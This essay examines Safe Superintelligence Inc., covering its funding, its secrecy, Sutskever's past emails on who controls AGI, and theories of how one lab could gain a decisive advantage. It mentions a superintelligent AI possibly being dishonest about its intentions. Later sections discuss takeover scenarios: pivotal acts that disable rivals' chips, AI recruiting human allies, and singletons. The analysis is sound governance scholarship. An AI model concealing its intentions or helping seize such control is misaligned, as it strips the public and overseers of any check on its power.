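# Legitimacy and power concentration in a secret project to build superintelligence

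## Safe Superintelligence and the questions its plan raises

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto, California, and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded it in June 2024 solely to build a safe superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. As far as anyone outside the laboratories can tell, no such system exists yet. SSI has about 50 employees and has raised roughly 8 billion dollars. By mid-November 2026, it had not shown the public a product, model or research paper.

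That combination raises a worry much older than the company, that one group might build a decisive technology alone and in secret, then decide for everyone else how to use it. Little of the published criticism names SSI. Most of it is about secret or single projects in general, so how far it applies to SSI depends on how closely the company resembles them.

### The company and its plan

Sutskever is the main reason investors and journalists pay attention to SSI. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, then co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and became its chief scientist. In November 2023 he joined other OpenAI board members in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within a week. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal, and he left in May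 2024. *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that he announced SSI a month later with Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple.

Two of the three founders remain. Gross was chief executive until mid-2025, when he left for Meta's new superintelligence laboratory, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company first. Sutskever then became chief executive and Levy became president.

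On its website, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it plans to build superintelligence as its first and only product, with no commercial releases before it. Other AI companies train a model, sell access to it, learn what goes wrong when people use it, and put the revenue towards the next model. SSI's founders want to skip these steps. They wrote that they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and that their business model would shield the work from short-term commercial pressure.

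Sutskever had some reason to want this. After ChatGPT's success OpenAI turned towards products and revenue, and the change reportedly left him and his team with fewer resources for research on the risks of advanced AI, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report from 2025. A laboratory with no products can't have that particular quarrel. (He has since softened the plan a little, saying in late 2025 that even a straight shot could involve gradual release.)

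SSI had about 20 employees at the time of the Journal's report, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than a thousand. By August 2026 it had over 50, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes. People who knew the company told the Journal that it discouraged staff from mentioning SSI on their LinkedIn profiles. One of them said job candidates had to leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering the offices.

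SSI is less unusual than the press coverage suggests. It belongs to a wave of "neolabs", research companies founded by well-known scientists who have left the large laboratories. According to Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, The Economist counted 29 of them in two years, with 23 billion dollars raised in total. Fewer than 35 per cent had anything on sale, and only slightly more than half had published code, so selling nothing is normal for a neolab and publishing no code is common. SSI stands out for its funding, which would be about a third of the 23 billion if the count includes it, and for keeping quiet about everything at once.

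### The money

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, with the investment firm Greenoaks leading the round. The chipmaker NVIDIA and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested around then, according to a Reuters report relayed by MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2025). SSI's valuation had risen more than sixfold in seven months, though the company had still released nothing that would let outsiders judge whether it deserved the rise.

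The third large investment came on 27 July 2026 from NVIDIA, which described it as "substantial" but gave no sum (NVIDIA, 2026). SSI also gets access to Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest computing platform. SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute, the processing power for training and running AI systems, tenfold within twelve months. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quoted the company's explanation that its research was now "worth scaling". Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

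The usual figure for NVIDIA's investment, $5 billion, comes from press reports. Bloomberg first reported an amount, and Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters then reported $5 billion, citing one person briefed on the deal. Later accounts often repeat the number without giving its source, which makes it look more certain than it is.

Published totals for SSI's funding also differ. The three rounds add up to $8 billion if the press figure is right, and that is the total given by both the Economist and FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), a forecasting firm's profile of the company. SiliconANGLE cites the data company PitchBook for "more than $7 billion", and Globes also reports $7 billion. Leaving out the first round would give $7 billion, though neither outlet explains its number. FutureSearch found totals in commercial databases ranging from $3 billion to $14.1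 billion, and calls the highest a fabrication. The best estimate available to outsiders is probably about $8 billion, most of it based on an unconfirmed report.

The $32 billion valuation is also getting old. It dates from April 2025, and nobody has published a newer one, although articles about the NVIDIA deal still used it.

### What SSI has released

FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) finds no model, product, paper or public demonstration from the company up to 14 November 2026, 29 months after its founding.

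For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, this seemed about to change. In early August Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides Management is an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just received access to the most important model release of the year. He didn't name the model. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reported that readers inferred he meant SSI's. It also reported that a commentator had added an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after its training ends. The next day Globes described how SSI's model apparently worked, including how its weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour)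 changed while it read a document.

No launch followed, though SSI could have a model that it chose not to release. In August, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 38 per cent. It later cut that to 8 per cent, and by mid-November to 5. The episode shows how quickly an investor's remark can turn into a technical description when the company itself publishes nothing.

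### The terms of the dispute

*Legitimacy* has two senses, and arguments about AI companies often switch between them. In the normative sense, it is the right to hold and use power over others. In the descriptive sense, it is the fact that those others accept the power. If the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and drivers obey a passer-by who starts directing cars, he has legitimacy in the descriptive sense, though nobody gave him the right to direct them. A referee who was properly appointed by the league but is booed by the whole stadium has legitimacy only in the normative sense. Investors' faith in Sutskever is evidence of acceptance, but only by a small and unusual group of people. It has no bearing on whether he has the right to decide anything for the rest of the world.

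*Accountability* is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question, sanction or replace the decision maker. For example, a tennis club's treasurer presents the accounts each year to members who can ask about them and elect someone else. If the members could do neither, the treasurer would be keeping them informed without being accountable to them.

*Power concentration* is a shift that leaves a few people able to decide matters for many, without effective checks. In an apartment building where residents vote on repairs, for example, one buyer might acquire most of the flats. The meetings may go on as before, but that buyer now settles every vote.

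The *single-project scenario* is a future in which one project gets far enough ahead to decide alone how the world uses superintelligence. The project would be like a household that owns the only generator in a village during a power cut lasting weeks. The household decides who gets light and heat, and even if it is generous, everyone else depends on its staying that way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to overcome all opposition a "decisive strategic advantage", and people disagree about whether any AI laboratory could gain one.

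### Three questions

**Does a small secret laboratory recreate the single-project scenario?** SSI is trying to build superintelligence, as in the scenario, without the intermediate releases that would normally show rivals and governments its progress. But its secrecy does not mean it is ahead. SSI has some 50 people and is only now getting a large computer, while competitors valued at around a trillion dollars already sell advanced systems. FutureSearch forecasts that SSI will reach a model in the class of the leading ones around April 2031, without having shown the public anything before then. That is one firm's guess from very thin evidence, and even if it came true, SSI would only have caught up with the leaders, not gained a lead that nobody else could close. The secrecy would matter most if SSI did pull ahead, because everyone else might find out late.

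**Who would decide how the finished system is used?** The company could build a safe system, as its name implies, without settling this question. Singh describes alignment, the technical problem SSI works on, as keeping an AI system's actions consistent with human goals, values and intentions. An engineer could solve that problem completely without determining whose intentions the system follows. A perfectly obedient system would be equally safe in this sense whether a United Nations committee or a single chief executive controlled it. The founders also did not explain at the launch how a company with "one product" would sell it, or whether the company would cap its investors' profits as OpenAI then did, as Hetzner pointed out.

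**Does freedom from customers also mean freedom from democratic control?** SSI's founders claimed only freedom from customers, and only from "short-term" pressures, but the suspicion is that freedom from democratic control comes with it. A company that sells AI has users who can leave, and it has to put its systems where journalists and independent researchers can test them. SSI has neither check. Still, a company can have hundreds of millions of users and answer to no electorate, so SSI may be giving up less democratic control than it first appears, because its rivals are subject to so little. SSI also faces pressure from investors and suppliers. Globes reported estimates that some investors were pressing Sutskever for signs of progress towards a launch, and NVIDIA is now both an investor and the supplier of SSI's most important equipment. These pressures do constrain the company, but it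 would be strange to count them as a public check, since they come from people who want a return on their money.

### The evidence

The little direct evidence about SSI consists of a mission statement of 223 words by the Journal's count, a few interviews with Sutskever, some posts, a joint press release, and what unnamed people have told reporters. Almost none of it describes the research. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one he had worked on at OpenAI, and he has said publicly that the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions, a claim nobody outside the company can test.

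According to its announcement, NVIDIA had "rare access" to SSI's closely guarded research before the deal. So one of the few outside parties known to have seen the work is a company that invested in SSI and supplies its chips. The investment is some evidence that the research impressed competent people, but very little evidence that the research is safe or that anyone has settled who will control the result.

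SSI's silence is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory would publish nothing if it were close to success and being careful, or if it had run into trouble and hoped to keep its valuation. FutureSearch gives a 42 per cent chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028, which would leave outsiders unsure of the reason for another two years.

Most of the evidence on the three questions therefore comes from elsewhere. Theorists have modelled technology races and asked when a leader can gain a permanent lead, and political philosophers have worked out what would give anyone a right to that much power. Historians can describe who held control in earlier projects, including OpenAI and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Lawyers can say which statutes apply to a company that has released nothing. Researchers have tested whether insiders could secretly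 turn an AI system to their own ends, and pollsters have asked the public who should be in charge. Almost none of this work is about SSI. It applies to the company only as far as SSI resembles the cases studied, and SSI's secrecy makes that difficult to check.

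## What the company and its founder have said about control

Sutskever wrote more plainly about control when he was at OpenAI than he has since founding SSI. Some of his emails from that time are public because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with him and left in 2018, later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages that came out in the case and others that OpenAI posted on its website in 2024.

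OpenAI chose which messages to post and blacked out parts of them, so its selection probably favours its side of the lawsuit. The wording seems reliable, though. The closing paragraph of the most important email is identical in OpenAI's copy and in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. OpenAI's copy also matches the lines in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, an article about the emails released in the lawsuit.

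### The email about openness

On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's public launch, Sutskever responded to an article about the danger of publishing AI research. As he summarised it, the article was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves too quickly for anyone to react. The argument was that if this can happen, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. In the same thread, on Internal Tech Emails, someone signing as "Demis", presumably Demis Hassabis of the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to a blog essay on whether AI should be open and asked for counter-arguments.

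Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* to show that Musk had never expected it to give the technology away. Sutskever co-authored that post in March 2024, three months before he announced SSI, so he apparently still stood by the remark.

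OpenAI's quotation from Sutskever stops just before a parenthesis, which VentureBeat printed. In it, he called sharing everything the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". That makes SSI's silence look less like a change in his views, because a company that can recruit on its founder's reputation has less need to publish papers.

This is a decent argument for keeping designs secret, but not for concealing who controls them, because nobody could use the names of board members to build a dangerous machine.

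### The email about dictatorship

*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes emails from 2017 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. On 12 July that year, Sutskever sent Musk and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, a plan for building AGI, which he thought might take less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI needed the best results in the field every year, more staff and about eight times as many graphics processors. It also had to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to new chips from a company called Cerebras. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This reads like a plan for the single-project scenario, or at least the start of one.

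Nine days later Brockman told Musk, copying Sutskever, that OpenAI would have to add a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually become a government project. He wrote two question marks in place of a date for the government stage.

The founders spent that September negotiating over who would control the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between him and OpenAI, described him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent of the equity. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though this would change quickly as the board grew. He had in mind a board of 12, or more like 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would have had a quarter of the votes on a board of 16.

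Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting, but on 20 September they sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts", objecting that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he didn't want such control. But he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They therefore expected him to keep control, whatever he intended at the time.

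Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, saying that a company on its way to AGI would matter far more than any individual who left it. They concluded that it was a bad idea to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you ..." when they could create a different one. Nine minutes later, Musk replied that he'd had enough and that discussions were over.

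The argument is about what the structure would let Musk do, so it holds even if he is a good person. The two men also worried about an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, and they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. They did not describe the better structure. In notes of a call that month, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out*, Sutskever mentions keeping the non-profit alongside an ordinary corporation and finds the idea "less appealing".

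They were also negotiating over their own equity, so the email should be read with some care. They admitted letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They wrote that they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug" while Altman stood his ground. People rarely invent confessions like that, so the email is good evidence of what they believed. It is less reassuring about what either of them would do under pressure, since by their own account they had nearly signed.

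Sutskever objected to one person controlling AGI, but not to one organisation getting far ahead or keeping its methods secret, both of which he had recommended in other emails.

### SSI's founding statement

The founders published a short statement in June 2024. OODA Loop quoted its main lines on commercial pressure at the time, and Singh was still quoting its central promise in October 2026.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Companies normally supply products to customers, so the plan only postpones commercial pressure until the system is finished. By then, SSI's investors would expect a return on billions of dollars, and the company would own a technology worth more than anything else on the market.

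The founders wrote that "our team, investors, and business model are all aligned to achieve SSI" before any of the company's three large funding rounds, so the statement can't describe most of the people who have since invested. Investors who share that goal can still disagree about when they want a return. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* lists Sequoia, the investor Yuri Milner and the Israeli firm OurCrowd among the backers. The article also suggested that NVIDIA would probably get its money back through SSI's purchases of its processors.

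The founders promise "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles". Although they were presumably thinking of meetings, an independent safety committee or an outside auditor is also management overhead, and a company would need some overhead of this kind to be accountable.

The founders never describe the business model that is supposed to shield the company from commercial pressure. They say it protects safety, security and progress, but they don't include control of the company among the things it protects.

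SSI's statement doesn't mention humanity, the public or governments, or say who should benefit from superintelligence. It calls safe superintelligence "the most important technical problem of our time" and discusses only the technical part. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and in 2016 Sutskever treated that shared benefit as the whole meaning of "Open".

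The statement is the company's main public account of itself. It keeps the secrecy and speed that Sutskever favoured at OpenAI but leaves out the two things he said would make them acceptable: benefits for everyone, and a structure that nobody could use to become a dictator. It would be unfair to make too much of the omission, because the statement is largely a recruitment notice, which ends by inviting engineers to join, and companies don't usually describe their governance in job adverts.

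### The 2025 interview

Sutskever has explained himself at greatest length to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel first interviewed him while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist. Their second conversation, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, came out in November 2025 and covered SSI's strategy. (A date of July 2026 for a Patel interview probably refers to this one, which Web Directions' *Ilya Sutskever* also summarises.)

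Patel suggested that ordinary people would notice little difference in their lives even as AI became extremely powerful. Sutskever disagreed. He said people shrug at AI news because they only see companies announcing investments too large to comprehend. He expected them to feel the technology's effects strongly once it had spread through the economy.

He was also puzzled that the models of the time did so well on hard tests and then made simple mistakes in use, such as fixing one software bug by bringing back another. One of his explanations was that researchers who want good scores at release choose training tasks that resemble the tests, probably without meaning to. Test scores could also overstate the abilities of a model built in a straight shot, which would go years without outside users who might notice its mistakes.

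This may be partly why he now gives more weight to gradual release. In daily.dev's summary of the interview, SSI emphasises continual learning and gradual release over trying to build a fully formed superintelligence. According to Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era*, Sutskever pictured something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", with a huge capacity to learn but relatively little knowledge at first. Copies working across the economy could pick up thousands of skills at once and pool them. He thought this kind of learner was 5 to 20 years away, a longer wait than is suggested by the phrase "within reach" at the top of SSI's website.

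Gradual release would let outsiders see and test the system, which would address one of the main complaints about SSI's secrecy. But it could also concentrate power further. If a company's model learns every job at once and combines what it learns, the company controls the combined knowledge, and each new customer adds to its lead.

According to Ojha, Sutskever also predicted that once AI begins to "feel powerful", rival laboratories will start to collaborate and governments will intervene. He may well be right about systems that people can see. The prediction applies less well to a powerful system that stays inside SSI, because only SSI's staff could be alarmed by it.

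His view of what a superintelligence should care about has changed as well. According to JNS, he said at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party that the goal was "a mankind-loving AGI". In the 2025 interview, he suggested AI that cares about all sentient life, including itself. The AI Corner's *Ilya Sutskever's New Playbook for AGI* describes Patel's objection that if most sentient beings in the future are digital, humans will be a minority of those the system cares about. Sutskever accepted the point and treated his suggestion as one serious option among several.

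The proposal has one attraction for people worried about power, because a system that cared about every sentient being would not simply obey SSI's chief executive. But it would not simply obey voters either, and a company of about 50 people would have chosen its values before anyone else had a say. SSI might not even know whether it had succeeded in building such a system. In a speech at the University of Toronto, Sutskever hinted that a superintelligent AI might not be honest about its intentions, according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*.

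In the Patel interview he also raised the possibility of capping the power of the strongest systems, and he expressed doubts about what role people would keep in the long run. His worry about power goes back to at least July 2023, when he spoke of how "vast" the power of superintelligence would be, as *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)* records. The idea of a cap is surprising, though, because his company plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible".

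OpenAI, his old company, has since proposed something similar in more detail. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published after pausing some of its training in September 2026, calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For now OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and it has published its own scores over time as a start.

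OpenAI has an interest in rules that would also slow down its rivals, but it identifies a real difficulty with any cap. It complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and nobody outside SSI can see SSI's standards. If only SSI could check whether it was keeping to a cap, everyone else would have to rely on its promise.

### Who controls SSI

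Sutskever can change his mind about any of this, as he did about gradual release. His statements to Patel don't oblige the company to act on them, though a charter or voting agreement could. SSI's website doesn't list directors or describe voting rights, duties in the company's charter, or rules for using a finished system. Some of that may be in corporate filings or private shareholder agreements, so SSI could have good rules that it doesn't publicize.

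The contrast with OpenAI is still odd. Details of the board Musk wanted in 2017, for a plan his co-founders rejected, are public. Altman's first sketch of OpenAI, from November 2015, is also public and already contained a rule about dangerous technology.

| Question | OpenAI drafts, 2015 to 2017 | SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is chief executive? | Musk, in his own proposal | Sutskever |
| Who holds the largest stake? | Musk, with 50 to 60 per cent | Nothing on the website |
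| How large is the board? | 12 directors, perhaps 16 | Nothing on the website |
| Who appoints directors? | Musk's funding round appoints four; common shareholders elect three; later investors and independents fill the rest | Nothing on the website |
| How can the board remove a director? | All but one of the existing directors must agree | Nothing on the website |
| Who can release technology that might endanger humanity? | The board must consent (Altman's 2015 plan) | Nothing on the website |

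SSI's reported valuations allow a rough guess about ownership. If they include the money raised in each round, investors bought a fifth of the company in September 2024 and about 6 per cent in April 2025, or about a quarter in total after dilution. The founders and staff would then have held most of the remaining three quarters until NVIDIA invested. Neither company has published the terms of that investment.

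On those numbers the founders could probably outvote the investors. That doesn't settle who controls the company, because some shares carry more votes than others and investors often negotiate vetoes. The public also doesn't know how the founders divided their shares, or what Gross kept when he left for Meta.

If SSI ever publishes its structure, a fair test based on the 2017 email would be whether Sutskever could take sole control of a finished superintelligence if he chose to. His good intentions wouldn't be a sufficient safeguard, since he refused to accept Musk's, and neither would his colleagues' freedom to resign. It's too early to call him a hypocrite, because SSI may have the kind of safeguard he wanted at OpenAI. But the public can't tell whether anyone has the power to fire him, even though he and Brockman offered in 2017 to make themselves "easily firable".

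### Critics who name the company

Much of the criticism that names SSI is about whether it will succeed. Hetzner (2024) was unusual in asking what would happen if it did, with questions about sales and profit caps.

When SSI launched, an analyst named Mehta said in Constellation Research's *Safe Superintelligence Inc. launches* that many people in OpenAI's circle had considered SSI's mission to be OpenAI's original one. He also passed on a joke that the new company sounded like "OpenAI Original", a comparison to Coca-Cola Classic. Read as a criticism, the joke implies that SSI will change as OpenAI did, which also began with idealistic researchers and later sold subscriptions.

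SSI's best reply is that it raised the money up front. OpenAI worked out in early 2017 that AGI would cost billions, and as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. SSI's first round alone brought in about seven times that total. SSI can therefore go several years without having to sell anything, a financial reserve OpenAI never had.

It may not last, however. SSI now wants ten times as much computing power, and the cost of computing pushed OpenAI to become a business. If SSI's research works, it will need far more money, and the people who supply it can ask for more in return. The comparison with early OpenAI seems more worrying now than it did in 2024.

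Mehta also doubted that the founders were clear about their milestones. Sutskever's remarks in the Patel interview partly address this. He said that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, since they know that adding data and computing power will get them something. Research has no such assured result, so a research company can't honestly promise one by a given date. Investors can choose to take that risk. James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, which hasn't invested, called it "super-high risk" in the Journal report that JNS relayed, with the possible reward of being part of "someone who is changing the world". Everyone else would live with that change without having been given a choice, and with milestones they would at least know how close it was.

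A more technical doubt concerns the SSI model that Globes described in August 2026, whose weights supposedly change as it reads. The experts Globes consulted thought SSI might have overcome some limits of existing models, but they were not at all certain that it had made a safer one. In the Hebrew version, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev was also sceptical, in a passage under a heading about constant learning as a possible obstacle.

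According to the Hebrew article, earlier attempts to let models learn while in use had caused them to lose information or their safety restraints, and the experts estimated that SSI had solved this problem. If so, a model that learns from its mistakes might become safer with use. But the experts were guessing about a system that SSI has never shown in public. Promises about the behaviour of a model that keeps changing would also be harder to enforce, because customers would be using a slightly different version from the one inspectors had tested.

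## Could one laboratory act alone? Models of leads and races

To recreate the single-project scenario, SSI would have to get ahead of every other laboratory, then turn its lead into control before anyone caught up or intervened. Theorists have argued for about two decades over whether any project could do this. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly AI can speed up its own development.

### From a lead to control

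In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get to decide the future for everyone. Katja Grace (2014) summarised his argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. She gives his definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination", which requires much more than having the best model on the market.

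A project must meet several conditions to gain and use a decisive advantage. It needs a lead over the next project, and in the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leaders were a few months to a few years ahead. The lead has to last, even though ideas spread and governments may regulate or seize whatever the leader builds. The leader also has to keep the system under one command. Grace points out that AI could outperform the rest of humanity combined without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different people controlled the copies of the AI. Finally, someone has to choose to use the advantage.

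SSI's "straight shot" plan matters mainly because it would keep the system under one command. A company that sells its models spreads their benefits among its customers during development, whereas SSI would keep every copy to itself until it had built superintelligence.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes the world that might follow as a singleton, a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states can't. But a bad one might last forever with good enough surveillance, and it would have no neighbours to overtake it, take in its refugees or show its people a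 better way to live.

His list of benefits includes preventing a small elite from taking enormous resources for itself by getting superintelligence first. He thinks a singleton set up beforehand could share those resources more fairly. So even someone who wants a single authority over superintelligence has a reason to object if one company builds it first and becomes that authority by default.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a reply that Grace published with her summary. He argued that a small group with better technology usually does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so the world overtakes it. He added that the group would normally make more money by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which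 he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same estimate, if SSI spent all of its roughly $8 billion in one year, it would need to become about 1,250 times more productive.

One reader objected that a project wouldn't need half the world economy if it could overpower the world's armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold increase would still leave his hypothetical team smaller than those armies. He also thought a company on its way to economic dominance was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's.

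Another reader brought up Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards each. Others pointed out that disease greatly weakened those empires and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that an AI system could find human allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. His reply is fair, but the comparison is also weak because SSI's rivals employ thousands of people with the skills to copy SSI, whereas the Aztecs had no steel industry with which to copy Spanish swords.

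### Pivotal acts

A laboratory might not need to dominate the world economy if it could stop its rivals with a single action. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, popularised the term "pivotal act" for a drastic use of AI that permanently changes the outcome. One such act would be for a group to use its system once to prevent everyone else from building another, for example by disabling the specialised chips they all need.

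The group's system would have to beat every defence at that one task, though it could be mediocre at others. A trial run would warn everybody, so the group would have to trust the system to work on the first attempt and to do nothing worse. It would also have to act before a government found out. The effect would have to last, and since people can make more chips, somebody would have to keep stopping them. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that an agency with a technological lead could use it to keep others from catching up. A group that did so for years would be running something close to a singleton, even if it had not intended to.

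The case for a pivotal act is that if most laboratories are about to build something lethal, stopping them could save everyone, including people who would have objected. But the group carrying it out would be relying on its own judgement that everyone else was dangerous, and if it was wrong, it would have attacked the world's computing industry needlessly. Rivals who suspected such a plan would also have a good reason to hurry or to strike first.

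SSI has published nothing to suggest it plans anything like this. But the idea weakens Christiano's objection, because a small team that can't easily outproduce the world might still be able to break something the world depends on. Secrecy would help it far more with that than with running an economy.

### The arithmetic of a lead

How much a lead is worth depends on how fast the technology is moving. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months, and the leader is *L* months ahead. The ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's is then

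ratio = 2^(*L*/*d*)

The advantage a four-month lead gives depends heavily on the speed of progress. The last column of the table shows the lead a project would need for a 10,000-fold ratio, Christiano's figure for the billion-dollar team.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio from a four-month lead | Lead needed for a 10,000-fold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 | About 13 years |
| 4 months | 2 | About 4.4 years |
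| 1 month | 16 | About 13 months |

A four-month lead is hardly noticeable in the top row, but in the bottom row it leaves the competitor with one-sixteenth of the leading laboratory's capability. The capability gap widens if the technology advances faster, even if the lead stays at four months.

The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If each system helps build the next one sooner, *d* shrinks with every generation. Grace describes Bostrom's scenario, in which a second project starts improving rapidly before the first has finished, but is still far behind when the first reaches superintelligence. If progress instead has to wait for computing power, experiments or factories, *d* shrinks slowly and followers stay close.

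The formula assumes that both projects improve at the same rate, but the leader's better system might let it improve faster. It also treats capability as a single quantity, and nobody knows how much power a project gains when its capability doubles. For example, a system twice as good at writing software doesn't give its owner twice the influence over a parliament.

Theorists differ over whether sudden jumps are likely. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Grace, said that in nine years of AI research he never saw one system design choice make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. Christiano, in the discussion under her summary, described how a company might suddenly become dominant without any technical jump. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might hold 90 per cent of what mattered.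 He thought this was not too likely, and even less likely if people saw it coming.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could gain such an advantage even if progress stayed fairly gradual. He described the post as an argument by analogy to historical cases and, after feedback, promised a significantly improved version, so it is weak evidence. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes the more common position that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if the resulting burst of progress is large enough. It also describes an alternative in which bottlenecks severely limit progress and competitors soon catch up.

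### The unilateralist's curse

So far, rivals have appeared only as a brake on the leader. Each of them is also another laboratory that might go ahead with something it shouldn't. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied situations where any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. In their model, *N* agents all want what is best for the world. The action is in fact harmful, but each agent sees its value only with some random error. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

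*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose ten laboratories each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that their system is safe enough to use. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With three laboratories that chance is 14 per cent, and with one it is 5 per cent. This can happen even if no laboratory is greedy or reckless. As Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, the most optimistic laboratory determines the outcome, much as the highest bidder wins an auction and may pay too much.

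AI laboratories don't make independent errors, though, because they read the same papers and hire each other's staff. Two of SSI's three founders, for example, came from OpenAI. If all ten laboratories made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong decision would fall back to 5 per cent, but asking the other nine for their opinion wouldn't help a laboratory catch its mistakes.

The paper's remedies all require agents to give up some independence. They can share their evidence, vote on the decision, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one worked case, where the break-even value is zero, the best rule is to act only if the estimated value exceeds 0.54 with two agents, or 1 with four. A well-meaning laboratory should therefore be more cautious when it has rivals, but a race makes it less cautious.

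OpenAI has proposed limits on superintelligence, and Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on them together, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. This is close to the voting remedy, but such an agreement binds only the laboratories that join. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the curse paper, describes a case in which five nations could each alter the climate. Four agree to accept a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It may be unfair to let the fifth nation vote at all. A laboratory that publishes nothing would have trouble showing the others that it would accept a vote it lost.

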